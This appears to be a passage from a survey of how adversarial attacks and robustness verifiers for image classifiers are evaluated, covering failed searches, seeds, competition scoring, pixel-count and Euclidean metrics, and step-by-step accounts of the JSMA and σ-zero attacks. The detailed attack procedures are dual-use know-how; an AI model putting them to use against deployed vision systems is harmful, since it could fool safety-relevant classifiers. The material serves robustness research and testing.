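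The same results show why it matters which inputs a method solves. König and colleagues define the marginal contribution of a verifier v to a group V as s(V) − s(V \ {v}), where s is the number of cases that at least one member of the group solves. On MNIST, Neurify ranked fourth of the five verifiers by number of cases solved but had the largest marginal contribution, because it solved many cases that none of the others did. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 cases when each ran for half an hour, more than either solved alone in a full hour. A developer with a fixed amount of machine time may do better to split it between two methods than to spend it all on the one that performs best on average.

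Marginal contribution can also be misleading. Among the three verifiers that run on GPUs, β-CROWN solved the most MNIST cases, 2,247 of 2,500, yet its share of the summed marginal contributions rounds to zero because the other two between them solved nearly all the same cases. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging the number of new cases a verifier adds over every order in which the verifiers could join an empty group. β-CROWN had the highest Shapley share of the three, 0.42, followed by MN-BaB with 0.39. MN-BaB solved more cases than β-CROWN at short times but fewer by the end of the hour.

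### Distance and confidence have the same problem

A failed search has no distance or confidence to report either. The 2016 paper that introduced DLV, the layer-by-layer search, defines its average distance as

Σ diff(x, x′) · D(x, x′) / Σ diff(x, x′)

where both sums run over the test images, x′ is the image that the search returns, and diff is 1 if the network gives x and x′ different classes and 0 otherwise. Failures drop out of both sums. The results below are for 500 MNIST images. The distances appear to be scaled for image size, since shifting 784 pixels by 0.1 would otherwise give 2.8, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

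| Search | Success rate | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| DLV, up to 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV, up to 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 |
| DLV, up to 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 |
| JSMA, smaller step | 92% | 0.11 |
| JSMA, larger step | 99% | 0.11 |

FGSM with ε = 0.1 has the smallest average distance in the table, but it failed on more than four images in five. JSMA succeeded on nearly all the images, and its average distance is only slightly larger. If each failure counts as an infinite distance, only JSMA has a finite median of the two.

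The DLV rows show the bias within a single method. Allowing DLV to change more values in the network's first hidden layer raised its success rate from 52.3% to 98% and its average distance from 0.19 to 0.27. If the distances stayed the same for the images it could already solve, the newly solved ones averaged about 0.36. The larger allowance looks worse on distance alone, but it may only have added successes on harder images.

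The remedies for time apply almost unchanged to distance. When a fixed-budget search fails at ε, the smallest distance at which that search would succeed is above ε, so the run is censored in distance just as a timeout is censored in time. A robustness curve, which plots the share of inputs still classified correctly against the allowed perturbation size, is in effect a survival curve with distance in place of time.

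Confidence is harder to handle because a failure has no obvious value. Suppose one method fools the model on 50 of 100 inputs with an average confidence of 0.95, and another gets the same results on those 50 and also fools the model on 40 more, with an average of 0.72 on those 40. The second method's average over its 90 successes is about 0.85, so it looks worse even though it matched all of the first method's results. A better measure is the share of all inputs for which the search found a wrong answer with confidence above a stated level, such as 0.9. A failure then counts as an input without such an answer.

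The inputs that a search solves fastest may also be those with the smallest distances and highest confidence. DLV took seconds to turn one speed-limit sign into another, at a distance of 0.06 and with a confidence of 0.99. It took about 20 minutes to turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, at a distance of 0.19 and with a confidence of 0.79. Two images don't establish a pattern, but if this one is common, a search that solves only the easy inputs will have misleadingly good averages on all three measures.

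### Seeds and restarts

Many searches make random choices, such as where to start or which pixels to try first. The seed, a number that fixes these choices, can decide whether a run succeeds. If an experimenter runs each input once and half of the runs succeed, every input might have a 50% chance of success on each run, or half of the inputs might always succeed and the other half never. The experimenter can only distinguish these cases by repeating runs on the same inputs. Five runs with different seeds would succeed at least once on about 97% of the inputs in the first case (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), but still only 50% in the second. Croce and colleagues' results for PGD look more like the second case, since thousands of extra random starts broke few additional images.

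A competition among tools for testing control systems provides unusually detailed data on repeated runs. The tools search for inputs that make a simulated system, such as a car's transmission, violate a stated requirement, a task known as falsification. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, asked for ten runs per tool and requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. A simulation here corresponds to a query to a classifier. They report the number of successful runs, and the mean and median number of simulations over those runs only.

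One requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. A counterexample is a sequence of throttle and brake settings that breaks this rule. ARIsTEO, which searches a faster-running approximation of the system and then checks its finds on the real model, found a counterexample in five of its ten runs, with a mean of 24.4 simulations in those five. Uniform random sampling found one in all ten runs, with a mean of 74.4. Although ARIsTEO's mean is about a third of that, if each of its failed runs used all 1,500 simulations, it needed (5 × 24.4 + 5 × 1,500) / 5 ≈ 1,524 simulations per success, about twenty times as many as random sampling.

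Neither comparison is quite fair to a user who can restart the search. If she gives up after τ simulations and tries again with a new seed, the expected total until the first success is

E[min(T, τ)] / P(T ≤ τ)

which is the average cost of one attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts. ARIsTEO's median over its five successes was 13, so at least three of the ten runs succeeded within 13 simulations. Restarting after 13 would cost at most 13 per attempt and take about 10/3 attempts, for a total of at most 43 simulations or so. That is fewer than random sampling needed, and restarting doesn't help random sampling, because each of its samples is independent of the ones before.

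This calculation is biased in ARIsTEO's favour because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the runs. A proper test would first choose τ using other requirements. Ten runs is also a small sample, and five successes give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true success probability. Still, the example shows that a search with a low success rate per run may be a good search with a badly chosen limit.

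Even when every run succeeds, the times can vary widely. One requirement in the competition is that five cars driving in a line keep a minimum distance from each other. Under one set of input rules, a tool called Part-X found a violation in all ten runs, but the mean was 607 simulations and the median was 156, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of its speed.

### A failed search is not a proof

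When a search fails, having tried more seeds makes the failure stronger evidence that no adversarial example exists, but doesn't prove it. If a search draws n inputs uniformly at random from the permitted region and none is adversarial, then with 95% confidence adversarial examples make up less than about 3/n of the region. For 10,000 samples that is 0.03%, so the region could still contain a counterexample. Gradient searches usually find adversarial examples far more efficiently than random sampling, but they don't sample the region uniformly, so this bound doesn't apply when they fail.

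Statistical estimates can also be wrong. Part-X gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that violate a requirement. For the five cars, both ends of the interval were zero to the precision reported, although Part-X had found violations in nine of ten runs under one set of input rules and in all ten under the other. A transmission requirement gave a similar result. Uniform sampling needed 74 simulations on average to violate it, which suggests that violations make up more than 1% of the sampled inputs, but the reported upper bound was again zero. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these intervals in depth, and Part-X and the uniform sampler may have sampled inputs differently. Even so, an upper bound of zero from such a method does not prove that a requirement holds. Nor did any of the tools find a violation for one of the competition's new synthetic models, which may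 satisfy its requirement or may just be hard to break.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built 26 networks of various designs and planted 206 counterexamples in them that the searches fail to find. To make each counterexample, they took an original input, changed its values at random within the limit ε and gave the result a wrong label. They then trained each network towards two conflicting goals: to misclassify the planted inputs, and to resist the adversarial examples that a search kept finding during training.

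The misclassification goal uses the loss

max{0, f_y(x′) − f_w(x′) + λ}

where x′ is the planted input and f_y and f_w are its logits for the correct and the wrong class. The loss reaches zero once the wrong logit is ahead by λ, so training doesn't push the margin any further. Zhou and colleagues found that a large margin made the planted inputs easier for searches to find. For the second goal they trained on perturbations from several recent rounds together, because the network otherwise tended to lose its resistance to earlier ones. Finally, they removed every case in which a stronger search still found a counterexample or in which the network classified the planted input correctly.

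In each remaining case, a strong search finds no counterexample even though the robustness claim is false. Zhou and colleagues created these cases deliberately, so their benchmark doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks. It also wouldn't be a neutral test for comparing search methods, because they selected cases that resist particular kinds of search. The benchmark is meant to test verifiers, which often run a quick search before they attempt a proof. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness in one of these cases must contain a bug. Zhou and colleagues found such bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

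Zhou and colleagues describe a set of problems in the 2023 verification competition for which no participant found a counterexample. The Marabou team claimed proofs for all of them, but these later turned out to be unsound because of how the tool used an external solver. A claimed proof can therefore be as unreliable as a failed search, and much harder to check than a counterexample.

### Checking a claimed counterexample

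Anyone with the model can check a counterexample by running the input through it, but the rules and results of the 2025 verification competition show that this check has complications in practice. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared seven tools on machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. It earned nothing for a timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown".

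Whoever proposed a set of problems also chose a time limit for each one, and the limits in a set could total at most six hours. The organisers estimated each tool's start-up time from trivial networks and adjusted the limits for it. Start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds, a difference that would matter a great deal under a 20-second limit. Unlike in earlier years, there was no bonus for speed, so a counterexample found after one second earned the same score as one found just before the limit. The scores therefore reflect how many problems each tool solved within the time limits, adjusted for wrong answers.

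Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. One set of problems is an exception because it encodes logic puzzles as neural networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and a counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution. For the other problems, when tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation. They ran that tool's input through the network with their own software, ignoring the output the tool had reported, and accepted the counterexample only if the output they computed violated the property.

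Kaulen and colleagues then found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, because different hardware rounds intermediate results differently. They had not seen this problem in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ in the check. For each tool, the table gives the number of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, and the number of proofs credited in the main part of the competition.

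| Tool | Incorrect or missing, no tolerance | Incorrect or missing, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Proofs credited, no tolerance | Proofs credited, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

The total number of errors rises from 62 to 495 under the more lenient check, although one might expect it to fall. The last two columns show that each tool's increase in errors equals the number of its proofs that lost credit, while its number of credited counterexamples stayed the same. Presumably, once the organisers accepted a borderline counterexample from one tool, they counted any other tool's claimed proof for the same problem as an error.

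The counts are hard to interpret because they combine two different faults, false proofs and claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample. It is also unclear which of the two scorings is closer to the truth. An input that violates the property only when the tolerance is applied may not be a counterexample on the organisers' machine, and the 382 proofs that SobolBox lost may include some that are correct for the network as it runs there. The choice of scoring also made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

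Minimum-norm searches are particularly likely to produce borderline cases. A simple safeguard is to require a small positive logit margin before counting a success, and to rerun the final input on a second machine. The time to the first counterexample should then be measured up to the point where the search reaches that margin, which makes it slightly longer.

The control-systems competition had similar problems. Its organisers checked whether each reported input was within the permitted range and violated the requirement. The throttle had to be below 61.2 degrees, and ARIsTEO found violations just under that limit. The results file stored fewer digits and rounded the setting to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected it as out of range. Another tool, FalCAuN, evaluated the simulated signals only at separate points in time. The checker also considered the signals between those points and could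 not confirm some of FalCAuN's violations.

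## Share of pixels changed

In a colour image, a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs from the original. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, define the number of changed pixels accordingly:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]

Here i runs over the N pixels, j runs over red, green and blue, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the L0 count applied to pixels, and the share of pixels changed is k/N. A grey-scale pixel has only one value, so the maximum is not needed.

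### Pixels and colour values

Some papers apply the L0 count to colour values instead of pixels. Changing only the red value of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image alters 1 of 1,024 pixels (about 0.1%) but 1 of 3,072 values (about 0.03%). If all three colour values of that pixel change, both shares are about 0.1%. The share of pixels is therefore between one and three times the share of values.

Carlini and Wagner count pixels, because they think it makes little sense for an attacker to be able to change one colour of a pixel but not the others. JSMA counts individual colour values, so they used both counts when they compared their method with it. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) also count colour values in *σ-zero*. Their method changed a median of 11 values on one CIFAR-10 model. Each pixel has three values, so the median number of pixels changed could be anywhere from 4 to 11.

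Converting between the number of changed pixels and the number of changed colour values after a search doesn't make a comparison fair, because the choice of count affects how the search behaves. If the limit is on pixels, a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change, so a good search will make use of all three. A search that minimises the number of changed values doesn't favour keeping its changes within a few pixels, so it will tend to look worse than it should when compared by pixel count.

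### How small a change should count

The formula counts every difference, however small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image. If the original came from an 8-bit file, its values all lie on these levels, so saving the changed image as 8-bit rounds any change smaller than half a level (about 0.002) back to the original value. The formula then counts the pixel as changed before the image is saved but not after.

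The number of changed values can depend heavily on whether an attack resets small changes to zero. When Cinà, Villani and colleagues removed this step from σ-zero, the median number of changed values on one CIFAR-10 model rose from 32 to 3,070 out of 3,072. Most of the additional changes were tiny.

It therefore makes sense to count changed pixels only after rounding the image to 8 bits and checking that it is still adversarial. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) finds that rounding mainly undoes the results of searches that make very small changes. According to Carlini and Wagner, it rarely affects FGSM with ε = 0.1. JSMA avoids the problem by setting each pixel it changes to fully black or fully white.

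Dense methods, such as FGSM, change nearly every pixel by design, so a share close to 100% is no measure of how well they search. A lower share may be due only to the image. If FGSM's step would darken a pixel that is already black, clipping to the valid range restores the original value, and a digit on a black background has many such pixels.

Rounding can also make a search that is able to change every pixel appear to change only a few. In an 8-bit image, every changed value differs by at least 1/255, so an image at Euclidean distance d from the original has at most (255d)² changed values. Carlini and Wagner report an average distance of 0.32 for their untargeted Euclidean search on ImageNet, which can change every pixel. At that distance, at most about 6,660 of the image's 89,401 pixels (7.4%) can differ after rounding.

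### The same share at different resolutions

One per cent of the pixels is about 8 in an MNIST image, 10 in a CIFAR-10 image and 502 in a 224 × 224 photograph. The number of pixels changed and the share can therefore rank two models differently. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch method changed a median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on a version of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine. The ImageNet model looks 25 times as hard to fool by number of pixels, but about twice as easy by share (0.10% compared with 0.20%).

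Carlini and Wagner observe that a search must change about 10 times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST. Their ImageNet images, at 299 × 299, have 114 times as many pixels, so they conclude that the share of pixels changed is much smaller on ImageNet. In their detailed results, this depends on the target class. The shares below are calculated from their average pixel counts.

| Target class | MNIST | ImageNet |
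|---|---|---|
| Easiest (untargeted on ImageNet) | 8.5 pixels (1.1%) | 48 pixels (0.05%) |
| Random | 16 pixels (2.0%) | 410 pixels (0.5%) |
| Hardest | 33 pixels (4.2%) | 5,200 pixels (5.8%) |

For the hardest targets, the search changed a larger share of the pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST. This may be because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which look nothing like the original, while MNIST has ten.

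Whether the share or the number of changed pixels is more useful depends on what the change represents. A sticker that covers 1% of an image does so at any resolution, but three faulty camera pixels are a smaller share of a large image than of a small one. Papers should give both, along with the image size.

### Few changed pixels can still be easy to see

The share of pixels changed doesn't depend on how much each pixel changes or where the changed pixels are. Turning a black pixel white counts the same as brightening it by one grey level, and 20 changed pixels scattered over the sky count the same as 20 in a patch of grass.

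Croce and Hein show three adversarial versions of one photograph. In the first, only about 20 pixels (0.04%) differ, but they are clearly visible because their colours clash with their surroundings. In the other two, 2.7% of the pixels differ, and the changes are visible in one but practically invisible in the other.

Software can detect sparse changes too. *USAD* (2026) tests three statistical detectors on adversarial examples in which the Sparse-PGD search had changed at most 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. In nearly every setting, two of the detectors caught essentially all the attacks (a detection power of 1.000). A search designed to evade these detectors might avoid detection more often.

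### JSMA: adding two pixels at a time

Finding the smallest set of pixels by trial and error is impractical because a CIFAR-10 image contains more than 10²³ different sets of 10 pixels. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't help directly either. Changing an already changed pixel slightly more leaves the number of changed pixels the same, so the gradient of that number gives no direction to move in.

Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem by using the gradient only to choose pixels. For an MNIST image and a target class t, JSMA works as follows:

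1. Compute how fast each class's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. In practice, Papernot and colleagues use the scores before softmax.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up the two derivatives of the target's score to get α, and add up the derivatives of all the other classes' scores to get β.
3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest −αβ. Brightening this pair should raise the target's score and lower the others' combined score.
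4. Set both pixels to white and exclude them from further changes.
5. Stop if the model now predicts t or the limit on changed pixels has been reached. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Papernot and colleagues use an example to show why the search considers pairs of pixels. One pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 over the other classes, while a second has −0.5 and −6. The first fails the test on its own because increasing it slightly raises the other classes' total output, and the second fails because increasing it slightly lowers the target's output. Together, their target derivatives add up to α = 4.5 and their sums over the other classes to β = −5.9, which makes the pair a strong candidate.

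With a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels, JSMA reached the chosen target in 97.1% of cases. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. When it darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the average fell to 3.62% and the success rate fell to 64.7%. The average may be lower only because the search failed on the harder cases.

JSMA never reverses a change, so a pixel that it whitened early stays white even if later changes make that change unnecessary. It also scales badly, because it has to examine pairs of values in every round. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but an ImageNet image has about 36 billion pairs of colour values. Carlini and Wagner therefore count JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. They report that its success rate drops sharply if it considers pixels one at a time instead of in pairs.

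Their own L0 method works in the opposite direction, starting with an adversarial example in which every pixel may change. It repeatedly restores the pixel that seems to contribute least to the misclassification and searches again with the remaining pixels, stopping when the search fails. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient at that pixel. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change instead left 1.5 times as many pixels changed, so a small change to a sensitive pixel can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

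### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

σ-zero replaces the count with a function that has a useful gradient. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th of d input values, the approximate count is

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),  with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.001 adds about 0.001 to this sum, a change of 0.03 adds about 0.47, and a change of 1 adds 0.999, so large changes count almost fully and tiny ones hardly at all.

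The method minimises this sum, divided by d, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong. While the prediction is still correct, the search mainly tries to change it. Once the model is wrong, only the count is left to reduce, and if this makes the model right again, the loss returns. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
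2. Move against the gradient by a step size that begins at 1 and shrinks over the run, then clip the image to the valid range.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which begins at 0.3.
4. If the image is adversarial, raise τ slightly to remove more changes. If it isn't, lower τ by the same amount.
5. Save the image if it is adversarial and has fewer changed values than the best one so far.

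In its first iteration, σ-zero scales the gradient so that its largest entry has size 1, and the step size is also 1. After thresholding, a value can keep its change only if its gradient is at least 30% of the largest in size. Unlike JSMA, σ-zero can change a value again at the next gradient step after resetting it.

The threshold matters more than adjusting it during the run. Adding a fixed threshold τ to the smooth count and the scaled gradient reduced the median number of changed values from 3,070 to 32. Adjusting τ during the run left the median at 32 and raised the share of images with at most 50 changed values only from 71.7% to 73.0%. Without gradient scaling, the median was 65.

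Both JSMA and σ-zero rely on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, but changing a pixel from black to white is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the effect that the gradient predicts for a newly changed pixel with the true effect on the model's scores. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

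The paper's own method therefore uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, but keeps a swap only if a forward pass shows that the loss has improved. When it kept every swap, the share of images that survived the attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. With a fixed limit on pixels, many more images survived σ-zero than a combination of three specialised searches. Part of this gap may arise because σ-zero looks for the smallest change that succeeds, rather than any successful change within the limit.

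### Hiding the changes

Croce and Hein found that altered pixels are particularly easy to see along horizontal and vertical edges, where a single wrong pixel interrupts a straight line even if its colour resembles that of some neighbours. Changes also stand out in areas of uniform colour, such as the sky. An earlier method limited every change to the same maximum size, but a change that is invisible in grass can still be visible against the sky.

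Their solution is to set a separate limit for each pixel. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and again over the pixel and the neighbours above and below. They take the smaller of the two and then its square root, σᵢⱼ. The new value must have the form

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ,  with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

where κ sets how strong the changes may be. Consider a dark pixel just to the left of a vertical edge. Its right neighbour is bright, so the horizontal deviation is large, but the pixels above and below are equally dark, so the vertical deviation is zero. The smaller deviation is then zero, and the search can't change the pixel at all. Because all three colours share the same λᵢ, the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker without taking on a new hue.

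These limits make the search much less successful. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with about 88% accuracy, the unrestricted CornerSearch reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels. With the limits, it reduced accuracy only to 52.4%, even though it could change up to 100 pixels. Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to work under the limits, and this version reduced accuracy to 27.6%. It always changed as many pixels as it was allowed, so its share of pixels changed reflects the chosen limit, just as the distance in a fixed-budget search reflects ε. Its changes were also easier to see at the same κ.

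### Run times for sparse searches

CornerSearch first tries every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white, and ranks the changes by how far they move the model towards a wrong class. It then tests random combinations of the best single-pixel changes, starting with two pixels and gradually allowing more. Because it stops at its first success, the adversarial examples it finds usually change few pixels.

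Croce and Hein report these average run times per image, without the limits on visibility. PGD₀ is their version of PGD with a fixed limit on the number of pixels changed, so it has no median.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median pixels | CIFAR-10, time | ImageNet, median pixels | ImageNet, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 2 | 3.6 s | 50 | 953 s |
| Pointwise Attack | 3 | 22 s | not tested | not tested |
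| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 11 | 283 s | not tested | not tested |
| SparseFool | 12 | 1.0 s | 101 | 17 s |
| PGD₀, one limit | – | 0.19 s | – | 13 s |

On ImageNet, CornerSearch changed about half as many pixels as SparseFool but took 56 times as long. The first stage of CornerSearch alone needs about 401,000 forward passes for a 224 × 224 image. CornerSearch failed on 6.7% of the ImageNet images, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them, so comparing medians is safer than comparing means. PGD₀, like ordinary PGD, needs a new run for each limit on perturbation size.

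These times are from 2019. In 2024, Cinà, Villani and colleagues reported that σ-zero averaged 1.2 to 5.7 seconds per image on four ImageNet models. Their hardware and models were different, but a careful sparse search on large images no longer needs to take 15 minutes.

### When the number of changed pixels matters

Croce and Hein suggest that the L0 count corresponds to faulty pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen. In each case a small part of the image can change completely while the rest stays the same. But a sticker covers a connected area, whereas a sparse search may scatter its pixels over the whole image, so a realistic test for stickers would require the changed pixels to form a patch. Faulty pixels occur wherever the hardware fails, while the search chooses the most damaging positions, so the result shows that a certain combination of faults would fool the model,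 but not how likely that combination is.

The count is probably most useful where each additional change makes the attack harder. Papernot and colleagues give malware as an example, since an attacker can't alter a program as freely as an image without breaking it. But if some features are easy to change and others nearly impossible, two adversarial examples with the same count may differ greatly in how practical they are.

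The number of changed pixels usually matters very little to an attacker who uploads an image file, because changing every pixel takes no more effort than changing ten. The count is also a poor measure of blur, compression or a change in lighting, which affect most of the image. A model could resist every change to 20 pixels and still fail when the whole picture becomes slightly darker.

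## Euclidean distance to the original input

The number of changed pixels ignores how much each pixel changes. Euclidean distance takes this into account:

d₂(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The sum runs over all n input values, so a colour pixel contributes three terms. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

### Scales and units

Papers apply this formula to pixel values on different scales. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, so turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same change gives 255, so a mismatch in scale is easy to notice. Both scales are still in use. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) computes its robustness limits on the smaller scale and multiplies them by 255 for its plots.

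Normalisation is harder to notice. Many models first subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation, which is usually about 0.225 for ImageNet models. This makes distances about 4.4 times as large, so a distance of 0.5 becomes about 2.2, and both are plausible. The standard deviation varies slightly between red, green and blue, so no single factor converts one distance into the other exactly.

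Some papers divide the distance by √n, which gives the root mean square change per value. The DLV comparison above appears to use this version. Carlini and Wagner call their own distance "root-mean-square", although their formula adds up the squares without averaging them. For images of one size, searches rank in the same order under both versions, but between sizes the two can differ a lot. A raw distance of 6 is a root mean square change of about 28 grey levels (out of 255) in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 4 in a 224 × 224 photograph.

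### One white dot or 150,528 tiny changes

Suppose one search turns a single black pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph white, and another changes every value by one grey level. On the 0 to 1 scale, the first Euclidean distance is √3 ≈ 1.73 and the second is √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52. The distances are similar, although the first change is a visible dot and the second is invisible.

The second case is realistic, because Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that people cannot see.

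Two other common measures, L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and L∞ distance (the largest single change), separate the cases sharply but rank them in opposite orders.

| | One pixel from black to white | Every value changed by one level |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1 | 50,176 |
| L1 distance | 3 | 590 |
| Euclidean (L2) distance | 1.73 | 1.52 |
| L∞ distance | 1 | 0.004 |

The distance that a search minimises affects how it spreads the change across the input values. In a simple model, a change δᵢ to the i-th value moves the score by wᵢδᵢ. If we ignore the limits of the valid range, a search can move the score as far as possible for a given L1 distance by putting the whole change into the value with the largest |wᵢ|. For a given L∞ distance, it should change every value by the full allowance, as FGSM does. For a given Euclidean distance, it should change each value in proportion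 to wᵢ, so that more sensitive values change more.

The last result follows from the squares in the formula. Raising one change from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11 to the sum of squares, while raising another from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. Spreading a change out therefore increases the Euclidean distance less than concentrating it does, although both increase the L1 distance by the same amount.

The ratio of L1 to L2 distance shows how concentrated a change is. It equals 1 if only one value changes and √n if all values change by the same amount. The Hoyer measure rescales this ratio:

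(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

This measure is 1 when a single value changes and 0 when all values change equally. In the example above, the white dot scores at least about 0.996 and the even change scores 0, so reporting this measure alongside the Euclidean distance would distinguish them.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used this measure to study Lp distances with p between 1 and 2, which replace the squares and square root in Euclidean distance with pth powers and a pth root. They attacked nine classifiers on four data sets. Because limits are not directly comparable across distances, they set each limit so that the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparse changes and smooth ones, which blurring barely alters. The best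 value depends on the weight given to each property, and it also varied with the model and data set.

### A found distance is only an upper bound

If a search finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8, the nearest one is at 0.8 or closer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this as d(x) ≥ ‖δ*(x)‖, where d(x) is the distance the search returns and δ*(x) is the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

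This causes no difficulty when two searches attack the same image on the same model, since the smaller distance is the tighter bound. Comparisons between models are riskier, because a large distance may mean either that the model is robust or that the search is weak. The problem can be serious, as with the MNIST network mentioned earlier, on which the search by Croce and colleagues broke far more images than other searches did. The table compares that network with a second one, giving the share of 500 test images that each network still classified correctly at a Euclidean distance of 2.0.

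| Search | Network trained against L2 changes | Network trained against L∞ changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Croce and colleagues | 68.0% | 3.2% |

Almost all of the second network's images have an adversarial example within that distance, but someone who used only DeepFool would wrongly conclude that this network is more robust.

A lower bound on the minimum distance limits how wrong such a conclusion can be. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes three main ways to obtain one, including formal verification and networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. For example, if a network's correct logit leads every other logit by at least 2, and the difference between any two logits can change by at most 4 per unit of Euclidean distance, then no adversarial example lies closer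 than 2/4 = 0.5. If a search has found one at 0.8, the minimum is between 0.5 and 0.8.

Lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example can be very loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, for ten MNIST images, the distances found with PGD were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds, on networks with normal or adversarial training. We can't tell from this gap alone whether PGD missed closer adversarial examples or the bounds were too low.

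### What exact solvers have found

On small networks, an exact solver can determine how close the nearest adversarial example is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, started from an adversarial example found with the Carlini-Wagner method and narrowed down the minimum distance by binary search. At each step they used a solver called Reluplex to check whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. If it found one, they lowered the upper end of the interval, and if it proved there is none, they raised the lower end. They stopped when the interval was shorter than 0.001.

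Reluplex works with linear constraints, which can express L1 and L∞ distance but not the squares in Euclidean distance. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested L1 and L∞, on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They tried all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, and repeated the test on an adversarially trained version of the network. With L∞ distance, the solver finished in 38 of 90 cases on the first network and 81 of 90 on the second. The minimal examples improved on the Carlini-Wagner distances by an average of 11.6% on both networks.

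In many individual cases the improvement was 30% or 40%, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Random starting steps helped little. A small first step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but choosing that step requires already knowing where the minimum is.

In a much larger comparison, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) ran six search methods and random noise on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. It then computed the true minimum L∞ distance with MIPVerify, the solver from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

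The best distances found averaged 4.09% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was smaller than one grey level. Faster settings did about as well, averaging 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, and took about 8 hours on one desktop computer. The full experiment with the solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

The excess was also very regular. A straight line fitted to the found and true distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so one could estimate the true minimum from the found distance. Such an estimate does not prove the minimum, and the fit would need checking on any new kind of network.

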